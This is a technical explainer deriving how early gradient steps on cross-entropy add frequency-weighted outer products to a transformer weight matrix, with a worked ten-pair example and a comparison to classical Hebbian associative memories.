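# Early gradient steps as frequency-weighted outer-product writes into transformer weight matrices

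## Background: embeddings, scores and the matrix between them

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a long series of weight matrices. The entries of these matrices start as small random numbers. Training changes them in many small steps, each making the training text a little more probable under the model. The first few steps can be described exactly, which is rare for neural networks. For a matrix that links input vectors to output vectors, the change has a short formula that depends mainly on how often one piece of text follows another.

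### Tokens and their two embeddings

Each piece of text is a token, which can be a single character, a fragment of a word or a whole word, depending on how the model's designers cut up the text. The most common method is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, as *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) describes. Vocabularies differ greatly in size. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses a vocabulary of 65 characters from Shakespeare, while *Exact Scaling Laws in a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) reports 50,257 tokens for OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

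A model uses two vectors for each token. The input embedding e_x represents token x as an input, and the output embedding u_y represents token y as a candidate for the next token. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) uses countries and capitals as its example. Given the input embedding of "France", the model should favor the output embedding of "Paris". The symbols e_x and u_y follow *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024), where x ranges over N inputs, y ranges over M outputs, and every embedding has d dimensions. In an ordinary language model, inputs and outputs share one vocabulary, so N and M are equal. But an input could also be a whole phrase, which would make N far larger than M.

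The simplest embedding is the one-hot vector, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) uses one-hot vectors. Any two of them are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), so tokens don't interfere with one another. But a matrix between one-hot vectors is a table with one entry per pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries for 50,257 tokens. Real models use shorter vectors, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). When the tokens outnumber the dimensions, their embeddings cannot all be orthogonal.

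### From a score to a gradient step

Between the two embeddings stands a matrix W with d rows and d columns. It turns e_x into a new vector W e_x, and the dot product of that vector with u_y is the score of output y, which practitioners also call the logit:

score of y given x = u_y·(W e_x)

The softmax function turns the M scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

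p̂(y|x) = exp(u_y·(W e_x)) / Σ_z exp(u_z·(W e_x))

With three outputs that score 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Adding the same number to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The margin is the score of the correct output minus the highest score among the wrong ones. When the model gives a single answer, it picks the output with the highest score, so the answer is right exactly when the margin is positive.

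In the training data, p(x) is the share of examples with input x, and p(y|x) is the fraction of those examples in which y follows. In the list of capitals, each country has one correct output, so p(y|x) is 1 for that output and 0 for the rest. In ordinary text, "Obama" often follows "Barack" (an example from Elhage and colleagues), but other tokens do too, so a good model has to match the whole distribution.

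Cross-entropy measures how far the model is from doing so:

L(W) = −Σ_{x,y} p(x) p(y|x) log p̂(y|x)

The loss for each observed pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output. In the example, the loss is 0.24 if the output with probability 0.79 is correct and 2.24 if either of the other two is. When W is zero, every output scores 0 and receives probability 1/M, so the loss is log M, or about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,257.

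The gradient ∇L is a matrix of the same shape as W. Each of its entries is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of W rises. Gradient descent moves W a short way in the opposite direction:

W_new = W − η ∇L(W)

η is the learning rate, a small positive number that the experimenter chooses. One step changes the matrix by −η ∇L(W), and we call this change a write. Theoretical analyses often use the gradient over the entire data distribution, but in practice each step uses a random batch. The batch can still be large. Bietti and colleagues used 512 sequences of 256 tokens per step, or about 131,000 tokens.

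If training changes only W, the loss is convex in W, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Cabannes and colleagues point out that the loss may have no minimum at any finite W and can keep falling as W grows without limit. This happens when every input has one correct output and W already ranks it first, because scaling W up then pushes the correct probabilities closer to 1. The end result of training is therefore fairly well understood in this simple setting, and most of the open questions are about how W changes during training.

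### How a matrix holds pairs

The outer product of two vectors u and e is the matrix u e^T, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of e. Its useful property takes one line. Applied to any vector v, it gives

(u e^T) v = u (e·v)

The result points along u, and its size depends on how well v matches e. The result is u if v equals e and e has length 1, and zero if v is orthogonal to e.

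Take France with input embedding (0.6, 0.8) and Paris with output embedding (1, 0). Their outer product is the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Multiplying it by France's embedding gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 in the first place and 0 in the second, which is Paris. Now add a second pair. Let Japan be (−0.8, 0.6), which is orthogonal to France, and let Tokyo be (0, 1). The outer product for this pair has rows (0, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the sum of the two matrices is

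W = [ 0.6  0.8 ; −0.8  0.6 ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Multiplying W by France's embedding gives (1, 0), and multiplying it by Japan's gives (0, 1). One matrix holds both pairs and returns each without error, although no single entry of W belongs to "the France fact" alone once embeddings spread over several coordinates. A matrix that works this way, storing pairs of vectors and returning one member when given the other, is an associative memory. The idea is decades older than transformers.

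The example works because the input embeddings are orthogonal, and it breaks down gradually as they overlap. Suppose Japan's embedding is (1, 0), so that its dot product with France's embedding, the overlap r, is now 0.6. The sum of outer products becomes the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and France now produces (1, 0.6). Paris still scores highest, at 1, but its margin over Tokyo has shrunk from 1 to 0.4 because the Japan pair adds 0.6 to Tokyo's score. This unwanted contribution is called interference. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits every recalled vector into a signal from the stored pair and noise from all the others, and the noise vanishes if the inputs are orthogonal and of unit length.

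The pairs need not enter the sum equally. In general

W = Σ_{x,y} w(x,y) u_y e_x^T

and the coefficient w(x,y) is the pair weight. Give the Japan pair weight 2 in the overlapping example and France produces (1, 1.2): Tokyo now beats Paris, and the model gets France wrong while it still gets Japan right. Heavy pairs can thus drown out light ones that overlap with them. Equal weights are no guarantee either. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, draw a case in which three pairs of equal weight, overlapping in both inputs and outputs, produce a wrong answer.

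Only d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, but independent random vectors are nearly orthogonal when d is large. Bietti and colleagues note that if each of a vector's d entries is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/d, every vector has length close to 1 and two different vectors have a dot product of order 1/√d, which is about 0.09 in the 128 dimensions of their experiments. A single unrelated pair of equal weight therefore adds little interference, although thousands of them together may add a lot.

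### Where such matrices sit in a transformer

A transformer keeps a running vector at each position in the text. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's input embedding, and each layer adds an update computed from it. The model then takes the dot product of the final vector with each output embedding to get the scores.

Because layers only add to this vector, part of the input embedding reaches the output unaltered. Along this direct path, the score of y after x is u_y·e_x, as if W were the identity matrix. A model with no layers has only this path, so at best it can reproduce bigram statistics, the probabilities of the next token given only the current one. The direct path can also include a trainable matrix. In the attention-only transformers of *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026), tokens enter as one-hot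 vectors and a final "output matrix" converts the residual stream into scores.

The attention output matrix is a different matrix, despite its similar name. It is part of an attention layer, which lets one position gather information from earlier ones. The layer multiplies each earlier position's vector by a value matrix, averages the results using a weight it computes for each position, multiplies the average by the attention output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. The attention output matrix can therefore link an earlier token to the output embedding of the token that should come next. The value matrix need not prevent this link. At its random initial values, it maps the input embeddings to new vectors that are also near-orthogonal in high dimension, so the new vectors can serve as input embeddings themselves.

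Feed-forward layers act on each position separately. The standard version has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, but Bietti and colleagues used a single matrix instead, which is a direct instance of W. In the account by Zhong and colleagues, feed-forward layers are the transformer's lasting memory, fixed once training ends, while attention builds a short-term memory from the current text and then discards it. *Bigram Subnetworks* gives evidence that feed-forward layers in trained language models hold token-to-token links. It reports that a subset of under 0.2% of a model's parameters, concentrated in the first feed-forward layer, is enough for basic predictions of the next token from the current one.

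In all these places, the single input e_x is an idealization. Past the first layer, the input to a matrix is usually a sum of several embeddings.

### Frozen embeddings

Ordinary training changes the embeddings along with all the other weights. In much of the theory, researchers instead draw e_x and u_y at random, keep them fixed, and train only W. Bietti and colleagues did this to avoid the difficult nonlinear dynamics of learning representations. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) does nearly the same, drawing the embeddings from the unit sphere.

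Freezing keeps every overlap constant, so two inputs that interfere at the start of training interfere to the same degree at the end. It also makes the loss convex in W, as above. But it rules out reorganizing the vectors, such as by moving the embeddings of "car" and "truck" closer together because similar words follow them. How much this matters depends on how fast the embeddings would otherwise move compared with W.

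### Token frequency

Some tokens are vastly more common than others. Zipf's law, which the linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularized and the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup had observed earlier, puts a number on the imbalance. In the plain form that *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion* gives, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the third a third as often. The general version numbers the tokens by rank and sets

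p(i) = i^(−a) / (1^(−a) + 2^(−a) + … + N^(−a))

where a is the Zipf exponent and the denominator makes the frequencies sum to 1. With a = 1 and 50,257 tokens, the most common token makes up nearly 9% of the text, and fewer than 200 tokens make up half of it. The remaining 50,000 share the other half.

Real text comes close. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.944 on OpenWebText and 0.935 on WikiText-2, a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. The fit is worst for the most and least frequent tokens, and Berman and Stapleton found that it improves with more byte-pair encoding merges. Kunstner and Bach found that the frequencies of the tokens that follow a given token also approximately obey Zipf's law. Pair frequencies are therefore even more uneven than single-token frequencies, which matters for any matrix whose pair weights depend on frequency.

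### Notation and central claim

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e_x, u_y | input embedding of x, output embedding of y |
| W | the matrix between them |
| d | number of dimensions of each embedding |
| N, M | number of different inputs, number of different outputs |
| p, p̂ | true probability in the data, probability the model predicts |
| η | learning rate |
| a | Zipf exponent |
| r | overlap, the dot product of two unit-length input embeddings |

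Notation varies across the literature. Kunstner and Bach use d for the vocabulary size and α for the Zipf exponent. Enoch and Dohmatob do the same, and use N for the embedding dimension.

The central claim is that when W starts at or near zero, the first gradient step on the cross-entropy loss adds to it a sum of outer products u_y e_x^T, one for each pair of input x and output y. Each product's coefficient reflects how much more or less often the pair occurs than a uniform guess would predict. On this account, W begins training as an associative memory of the pair frequencies in the data. Bietti and colleagues derived the gradient with respect to W for frozen embeddings, and Im and colleagues found weights of the predicted form in transformers they trained on natural text.

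## The first gradient step on a single matrix

The claim follows from the chain rule. We keep the embeddings fixed, so that only W changes, and start with a single training example in which output y follows input x.

### The gradient for one example

Let s_k = u_k·(W e_x) be the score of output k. The loss on this example is

ℓ = −s_y + log Σ_k exp(s_k)

W affects the loss only through the M scores, so the gradient depends on how the loss changes with each score and how each score changes with W.

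Differentiating the logarithm with respect to s_k gives exp(s_k) / Σ_z exp(s_z), which is the predicted probability p̂(k|x). The term −s_y adds −1 for the correct output and nothing for the others, so

∂ℓ/∂s_k = p̂(k|x) − 1[k = y]

where 1[k = y] is 1 if k is the correct output and 0 otherwise. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the same identity in vector form, as the predicted distribution minus the target distribution. Both distributions sum to 1, so the M derivatives sum to zero.

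For the dependence on W, write the score as a double sum over the entries of the matrix:

s_k = Σ_{i,j} (u_k)_i W_ij (e_x)_j

The entry W_ij appears once, multiplied by (u_k)_i (e_x)_j. Collecting these derivatives for all i and j gives the outer product u_k e_x^T. The chain rule then multiplies the two derivatives and sums over the outputs:

∇ℓ = Σ_k (p̂(k|x) − 1[k = y]) u_k e_x^T = (Σ_k p̂(k|x) u_k − u_y) e_x^T

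The sum in the last bracket is the average output embedding under the model's current prediction. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the write is

η (u_y − Σ_k p̂(k|x) u_k) e_x^T

This is a single outer product, so it has rank one (the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it). If e_x has length 1, the write moves W e_x toward the embedding of the output that occurred and away from the average embedding of the outputs the model predicted. For any other input x′, it moves W e_x′ by the same vector, scaled by the overlap e_x·e_x′.

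*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes et al.) rearranges the write as η (1 − p̂(y|x)) (u_y − ε) e_x^T, where ε is the average of the wrong outputs' vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The factor 1 − p̂(y|x), which scales the write, is the total probability the model gave to wrong outputs. When the matrix starts at zero, this factor is 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of possible outputs, so it is close to 1 for a large vocabulary.

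*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that in any linear layer trained by gradient descent, each example adds the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input, so rank-one updates are not specific to language models or cross-entropy. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) builds on this result with networks that store the pairs of error signals and inputs themselves in a growing database. In a deep network the error signal can be any vector, but here it is always a combination of the M output embeddings whose coefficients are differences between probabilities.

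### From one example to all the data

Now average the gradient over the training data. Among the examples with input x, output k is correct in a fraction p(k|x) of cases, so 1[k = y] averages to p(k|x). The prediction p̂(k|x) is the same in all of them. Weighting each input by its frequency p(x) gives

∇L(W) = Σ_x Σ_k p(x) (p̂(k|x) − p(k|x)) u_k e_x^T

Bietti and colleagues prove this formula as Lemma 1 of *Birth of a Transformer*. It holds for every W, trained or untrained. Apart from the minus sign of gradient descent, each coefficient is the input's frequency times the residual, the output's true probability minus its predicted probability.

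With W = 0, every prediction is 1/M, so one step of gradient descent gives

W₁ = η Σ_{x,y} (p(x,y) − p(x)/M) u_y e_x^T

where p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) is the share of all examples that consist of the pair x, y. The same matrix has a second form that is sometimes easier to read:

W₁ = η Σ_{x,y} p(x,y) (u_y − ū) e_x^T

Here ū is the mean of the M output embeddings. The two forms agree because, for each input x, the terms with ū sum to p(x) ū, and subtracting this sum lowers the coefficient of every output embedding by p(x)/M.

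The vector e_x^T determines which inputs the stored pair affects. The difference u_y − ū is the direction in which W e_x moves, toward y and away from the average output. The frequency p(x,y) weights that movement by how often the pair occurs in the data. The learning rate η scales every pair's contribution equally. Because the embeddings have length near 1 in any dimension d, the size of the change to W e_x does not depend on d, so Cabannes and colleagues keep η of the same order as d grows.

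The pair weight after one step is thus η times

p(x,y) − p(x)/M = p(x) (p(y|x) − 1/M)

The weight of a pair (x, y) is positive if y follows x more often than a uniform guess would predict, negative if less often, and zero if exactly as often. Im and colleagues obtain the same expression for their output matrix, where the tokens are one-hot, so the pair weights are the matrix entries. They call −p(x)/M a centering term because it makes the weights for each input sum to zero.

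Centering also limits the rank of W₁. W₁ maps every vector to a combination of the M vectors u_y − ū. These sum to zero, so at most M − 1 of them are independent, and the rank of W₁ is at most M − 1. With two outputs, every write lies along u_1 − u_2 and the gradient has rank one. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to solve a two-pair case exactly. The rank also cannot exceed N or d. In a language model with 50,257 outputs and a few thousand dimensions, d is the limit that matters.

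### A worked example with ten pairs

Take three inputs, A, B and C, and three outputs, X, Y and Z. The training data consists of ten observed pairs: A→X four times, A→Y twice, B→Y three times and C→Z once. The uniform guess is 1/3. For A→X, the frequency of A is 0.6 and X follows it two thirds of the time, so the weight is 0.6 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.2. With η = 1, the full set of pair weights is:

| Input | p(x) | Times seen with X, Y, Z | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Weight of Z |
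|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0, 3, 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.033 | −0.033 | 0.067 |

The pair A→Y has weight zero although it occurred twice. Before dividing by ten, each of the two A→Y examples raises the weight by 2/3, and each of the four A→X examples lowers it by 1/3, so the changes cancel. Y follows A a third of the time, which is what a model with no knowledge already predicts, so there is no error to correct.

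Y's weight of zero is still informative, because it is higher than the −0.2 of Z, which never followed A. If the embeddings are orthogonal and of unit length, the weights in the table are also the scores after the step. The softmax then gives X, Y and Z probabilities of about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 after A, while the true values are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. One step puts the three outputs in the right order but moves the probabilities only part of the way to their true values. The average loss falls from 1.10 to 0.96.

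B→Y and A→X have the same weight, 0.2, although A→X occurred more often, because the A→Y examples lower the weight of A→X, while B has only one output and so no competing examples. Y beats its rivals by 0.3 after B, and Z beats its rivals by 0.1 after C. For an input with a single correct output, the margin after one step is η p(x) when the embeddings are orthogonal, since the centering term is the same for every output and cancels. All three inputs now have the right top answer, but C's has the smallest margin because C is rare. When the embeddings overlap, the number of rare inputs that keep the right top answer depends on the dimension and the frequencies.

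With one-hot embeddings, W₁ is the transpose of this table, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Its three rows sum to zero, so it has rank 2, which is M − 1.

### What centering changes

With orthogonal output embeddings of equal length, leaving out the centering term would add the same amount to every output's score for a given input. Such a shift doesn't change the softmax's output, so the centered and uncentered matrices would make identical predictions.

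Random embeddings come close to this case. The mean of M independent random vectors of length 1 has a length of about 1/√M, or 0.0045 for 50,257 outputs. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* therefore replaces u_y − ū with u_y in the proof of its main theorem. The replacement is less safe if the output embeddings share a common component, so that each u_y is the sum of a fixed vector c and a part specific to y. Subtracting ū removes c, but an uncentered write would store c with every pair, and any output whose specific part points along c would then score higher after every input, regardless of the data.

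The comparison with a uniform guess has a consequence that is easy to miss: the first write does not correct for how common an output is overall. In the ten pairs, Y makes up half of all outputs but only a third of those after A. Seeing A should therefore lower one's estimate of Y, yet the pair weight is zero, not negative. The weight splits into two parts:

p(x,y) − p(x)/M = [p(x,y) − p(x) p(y)] + p(x) [p(y) − 1/M]

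The first bracket measures whether x and y occur together more often than chance. The rest depends only on how common each one is. For A→Y the two parts are −0.1 and 0.1. In English text, a token such as "the" gets a positive weight after almost any input it can follow, because it is common. Summed over all pairs, the frequency-only part is a single outer product of the vector Σ_y (p(y) − 1/M) u_y with the average input embedding Σ_x p(x) e_x. The first write therefore stores overall output frequencies as well as associations between particular tokens.

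Pairs like A→Y, which occurred but have negative weights, are unusual in a large vocabulary. With 50,257 outputs, a pair that occurred once has a positive weight unless its input occurred more than 50,257 times. For an input that occurred 500,000 times, outputs that followed it fewer than ten times have negative weights. Nearly all other negative weights are tiny and belong to the vast number of pairs that never occurred.

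### Starting from small random weights

A common random initialization, which Cabannes and colleagues also use, draws each entry of the initial matrix W₀ independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d. If the embeddings have length 1, the initial score u_k·(W₀ e_x) is also Gaussian with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1/√d, or about 0.09 for d = 128.

This noise makes the first write, W₁ − W₀, only slightly different from the write from a zero start. A score of 0.09 instead of 0 multiplies the predicted probability by about 1.09, so typical predictions are within 10% of 1/M. The centering term p(x)/M changes by the same proportion. The frequency p(x,y) comes from the data, so it does not change.

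The noise matters more for the scores themselves, because W₀ remains in the matrix. Bietti and colleagues argue that it plays a minor role because, as d grows, its contribution to any score shrinks toward zero, while a stored pair's contribution settles near its pair weight. This is right for a fixed pair weight, but after one step the pair weight may be far below the noise. With η = 1, a pair that makes up one in a thousand examples adds about 0.001 to its score, against noise of 0.09 in 128 dimensions. At this rate, the pair would need nearly 90 steps to match the noise. Even in 10,000 dimensions, the noise would be 0.01. Early in training, therefore, the change W − W₀ is much better described as a memory of pair frequencies than W is. An experimenter who has saved the initial weights can compute that change exactly.

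A random start also avoids a problem with normalization, which most transformers use to rescale vectors to a standard length. If the model divides W e_x by its length before computing the scores, starting at W = 0 would mean dividing by zero. Bietti and colleagues also derive the gradient with normalization. Normalization multiplies each write by 1/|W e_x| and removes the part of the output embedding that lies along W e_x. Under the random start, W₀ e_x has a length close to 1 and is nearly orthogonal to every output embedding, so both changes are small at first.

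### Batches and weight decay

For a random batch of B examples, the derivation goes through unchanged, with the pair's share of the batch, q(x,y), in place of its share of the data:

W₁ = η Σ_{x,y} q(x,y) (u_y − ū) e_x^T

If an input is missing from the batch, the step writes nothing for it. If the input is present but an output never follows it, that pair receives only the centering term, −q(x)/M. Ten random draws from the distribution in the table would miss C about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

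When each input has one correct output, the choice of batch affects the size of an input's write but not its direction. Chen and colleagues calculate how reliable the size is by dividing the squared length of the input's average gradient by the gradient's variance from batch to batch, which gives B p(x) / (1 − p(x)). For C, this ratio is 1.1 with a batch of 10 and 111 with a batch of 1,000, so with the larger batch the size of C's write is accurate to within about 10%. When several outputs can follow an input, their proportions also vary from batch to batch, which makes the direction of the write random too.

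Rare pairs are poorly sampled even in large batches. If tokens were independent draws, a pair with a true frequency of one in a million would appear in only about 12% of batches of 131,000 tokens, the size that Bietti and colleagues used. When it did appear, its share of the batch would be at least 7.6 times its true frequency. The average over many batches is correct, but the write from any single batch gives most rare pairs either too much weight or none.

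Splitting the same data across many steps makes little difference if the steps are tiny, because each write barely changes the predictions for the next example. Ten single-example steps with rate η/10 produce nearly the same matrix as one step with rate η on all ten examples. The equivalence fails when the steps are large. Cabannes and colleagues argue that many small batches with a large learning rate lead toward equal weights for all inputs seen, whereas one large batch weights them by frequency.

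Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With decay strength λ, the update becomes

W_new = (1 − ηλ) W − η ∇L(W)

Weight decay has no effect on the first step if W starts at 0. If W starts at a random W₀, weight decay multiplies W₀ by 1 − ηλ, which is 0.9999 for η = 1 and the λ of 0.0001 that Bietti and colleagues use. On later steps it shrinks the initial noise and all earlier pair weights by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

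### What stays exact after the first step

Lemma 1 makes no assumption about W, so every later gradient is also a sum of outer products u_k e_x^T. After any number of steps, with or without weight decay, the matrix therefore has the form

W = α₀ W₀ + Σ_{x,y} w(x,y) u_y e_x^T

for some number α₀ and some pair weights w(x,y). Momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier gradients to each new one, preserves this form too. The pair weights for each input also continue to sum to zero, since the true and predicted probabilities both sum to 1 at every step. In *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, Cabannes and colleagues express the same constraint geometrically: apart from the contribution of the starting point, W never leaves the space that the matrices (u_j − u_k) e_x^T span. The limit of M − 1 on the rank of the learned part thus holds throughout training.

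The single-example result is just as general. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies it to a matrix that already holds many facts, and proves that one step on a new fact adds a rank-one outer product. This step subtracts an average weighted by the trained model's current predictions instead of the plain mean ū.

The pair weights in the exact form are a complete record of the writes, but they can't all be recovered from the finished matrix when there are more tokens than dimensions. In that case the embeddings are linearly dependent, so different sets of pair weights can produce the same matrix. For example, with 50,257 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, there are about 2.5 billion pair weights but only a million matrix entries.

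The link to frequencies, by contrast, is exact only where the predictions are uniform. To see how it begins to fail, suppose that the embeddings are orthogonal and of unit length and that the scores are still small. The softmax is then nearly linear:

p̂(k|x) ≈ (1 + s_k − s̄) / M

where s̄ is the average score over the outputs. *GaLore* (2024), which introduces a method for training with less memory, uses a similar small-score result for the gradient of the softmax loss. Inserting the scores from the first step shows that the second write has the same pair weights as the first, except that those of input x are smaller by a fraction of about η p(x)/M. For A in the ten-pair example, the fraction is 0.6/3 = 0.2, so the weight written for A→X should fall from 0.2 to 0.16. The exact value is 0.159. For B→Y the write falls only from 0.2 to 0.179, because B is less frequent. The proportions between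 inputs have begun to drift after a single step.

Im and colleagues bound the drift for the output matrix of their transformer, starting from either zero or sufficiently small random values. As long as sη stays below a limit that depends on the length of the text and the number of layers, the matrix after s steps differs from sη times the centered pair frequencies by at most 3s²η². This difference is measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. The stored frequencies grow in proportion to sη and the error bound grows in proportion to (sη)², so the frequency description is most accurate when sη is small. At sη = 0.01, the error is at most 0.0003. For comparison, the pair weights in the table, multiplied by 0.01, have a size of 0.0038 on the same measure.

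With a large vocabulary, this early period can last well after scores stop being small. Suppose an input has one correct output, whose score is 5 higher than all the others. With three outputs, the model would give the correct one a probability of 0.987, leaving almost no residual. With 50,257 outputs, the probability is only 0.003, so the next write for that input is still 99.7% of its original size. The weights depart from the frequencies only as the score approaches log M, about 10.8, which happens first for frequent inputs.

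## Comparison with Hebbian memory models

Memory models that add up outer products date from around 1970, when several researchers were trying to explain how nerve cells could store associations. In these models, a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together, a principle that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. The first cross-entropy write has almost the same formula, but the resemblance weakens as training goes on.

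### The classical models

Hebb proposed in 1949 that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active at the same time. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, reprints a review that explains the proposal with three cells. Cells A and B both connect to cell C. An impulse from B always makes C fire, while A's connection is too weak to have any effect. If an impulse from A arrives just as B makes C fire, A's connection strengthens, and afterwards A may be able to make C fire alone.

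For many cells at once, let k be the vector of input activities and v the vector of output activities. The weight from input cell j to output cell i changes by η v_i k_j, so the change to the whole matrix is an outer product:

ΔW = η v k^T

This is the Hebbian update. It is local, meaning that the change in each weight depends only on the activity at its two ends.

Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, applied this update to one group of neurons that projects to another. After the matrix has stored many pairs, presenting one input pattern retrieves its partner plus noise from the other pairs. Anderson also gave a non-biological argument for the product form. Suppose the memory may store any function h(f) of an input pattern f. It should respond strongly when f is presented again, so f·h(f) should be large, but a long h(f) adds noise to every other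 recall. For a given length, the dot product is largest when h(f) points along f, so the best choice is to store f itself, up to a constant factor.

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, arrived at the same matrix, a constant c times the sum of the products x_p q_p^T, where q_p is the key of pair p and x_p is its data. Applying it to the key of pair r gives

c |q_r|² x_r + c Σ_{p≠r} (q_p·q_r) x_p

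We have called the sum over the other pairs interference, and Kohonen called it crosstalk. Kohonen also showed that the memory can work with much of the matrix missing. In a simulation with patterns of 140 elements, 4,000 randomly placed connections replaced the 19,600 entries of the full matrix. The memory still rebuilt both of its stored patterns from keys that resembled them but lacked some elements.

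*Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) describes an earlier model, the associative net, which uses switches instead of adjustable weights. Input lines cross output lines, with a switch at every crossing. A switch turns on the first time both of its lines carry a pulse and then stays on.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, stored single patterns rather than pairs. Every neuron connects to every other, so each pattern serves as both input and output, and the network recalls the whole pattern from a large enough part of it. It does this by updating its neurons repeatedly until their states stop changing, whereas a matrix between embeddings gives its answer in one multiplication.

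### The Hebbian update and the first write

Suppose a Hebbian memory starts at zero and receives B presentations, numbered by t. Its matrix is then

W = η Σ_t v_t k_t^T

One gradient step on a batch of B examples, also from zero, gives

W₁ = (η/B) Σ_t (u_{y_t} − ū) e_{x_t}^T

The input embedding e_x takes the place of the input activity k, and the centered output embedding u_y − ū takes the place of the output activity v. Each example adds its own outer product to the sum, and the order of the examples doesn't matter. A pair that occurs n times is added n times, so its share of the total is n/B. The first write therefore weights pairs by frequency in the same way that repetition does in a Hebbian memory.

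The associative net does not count occurrences, because a switch that is already on cannot record another one. This can cause errors even when every pair occurs only once. Willshaw and colleagues give an example with eight input lines, eight output lines and four pairs of patterns, each with three active lines on either side. Storing the four pairs turns on 32 of the 64 switches. An output line fires if it receives a pulse from all three active inputs. Three of the input patterns recall the right outputs, but inputs 1, 2 and 3 recall output 3 as well as the correct outputs 4, 6 and 7. If each crossing instead counted the pairs that had used it, outputs 4, 6 and 7 would receive totals of 5, 4 and 4, and output 3 would receive 3. Selecting the three outputs with the highest totals would then give the correct result for all four patterns.

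A later version of the net, also in Willshaw's thesis, turns old switches off at random as new pairs arrive. In this version, repeating a pair makes its switches more likely to be on. But that probability cannot exceed 1, while a Hebbian weight has no upper limit.

The match with Kohonen's memory is exact in one case. To classify patterns, Kohonen stored each one with a one-hot output vector that marked its class, then chose the class with the largest recalled value. That value is the sum of the dot products between the new pattern and the stored patterns of the class. A softmax classifier trained on the same patterns for one full-batch gradient step from zero weights computes the same sums, up to a constant factor, minus a centering term that is equal for all classes. The two methods therefore choose the same class for every input, even when the patterns overlap.

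### Where the output activity comes from

The Hebbian update multiplies the input activity by the output activity. If W starts at zero, its output W e_x is also zero, and multiplying that output by the input would write nothing, so v must come from something other than W's output.

In the three-cell example, cell B supplies this signal. Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö (1981), in *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems*, call such signals forcing stimuli, which hold the output lines at the desired response during learning and are absent during recall. In language-model training, the actual next token has this role. Using a label is therefore consistent with the classical models.

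Hebbian memory models and cross-entropy training differ in how the label reaches the matrix. In a Hebbian model, a forcing stimulus makes the output cells active. Nothing in cross-entropy training sets the output of W to u_y, and the label enters only through the loss. Backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output backward, then sends the vector u_y − ū to W. If other layers lie between W and the scores, their weights alter this vector as it passes back through them. The change in an entry of W then depends on weights elsewhere in the network, so the update is no longer local in Hebb's sense.

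### Subtracting a mean

Several classical models also measured activity relative to an average. Anderson assumed that the elements of a pattern average zero, which gives a nearly optimal signal-to-noise ratio. Because neurons cannot fire at negative rates, Anderson defined activity as the deviation from a neuron's resting rate.

Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories*, write Hopfield's rule in a similar way. Storing a pattern y of zeros and ones changes the weight between neurons i and j by

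(y_i − q)(y_j − q)

with q = 1/2, the average activity of a random pattern. Setting q = 0 recovers the plain Hebbian rule. With q = 1/2, two inactive neurons also strengthen their connection, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. The course notes *The Hopfield model* describe this as one of the rule's odd features and say only that the rule "could be called Hebbian".

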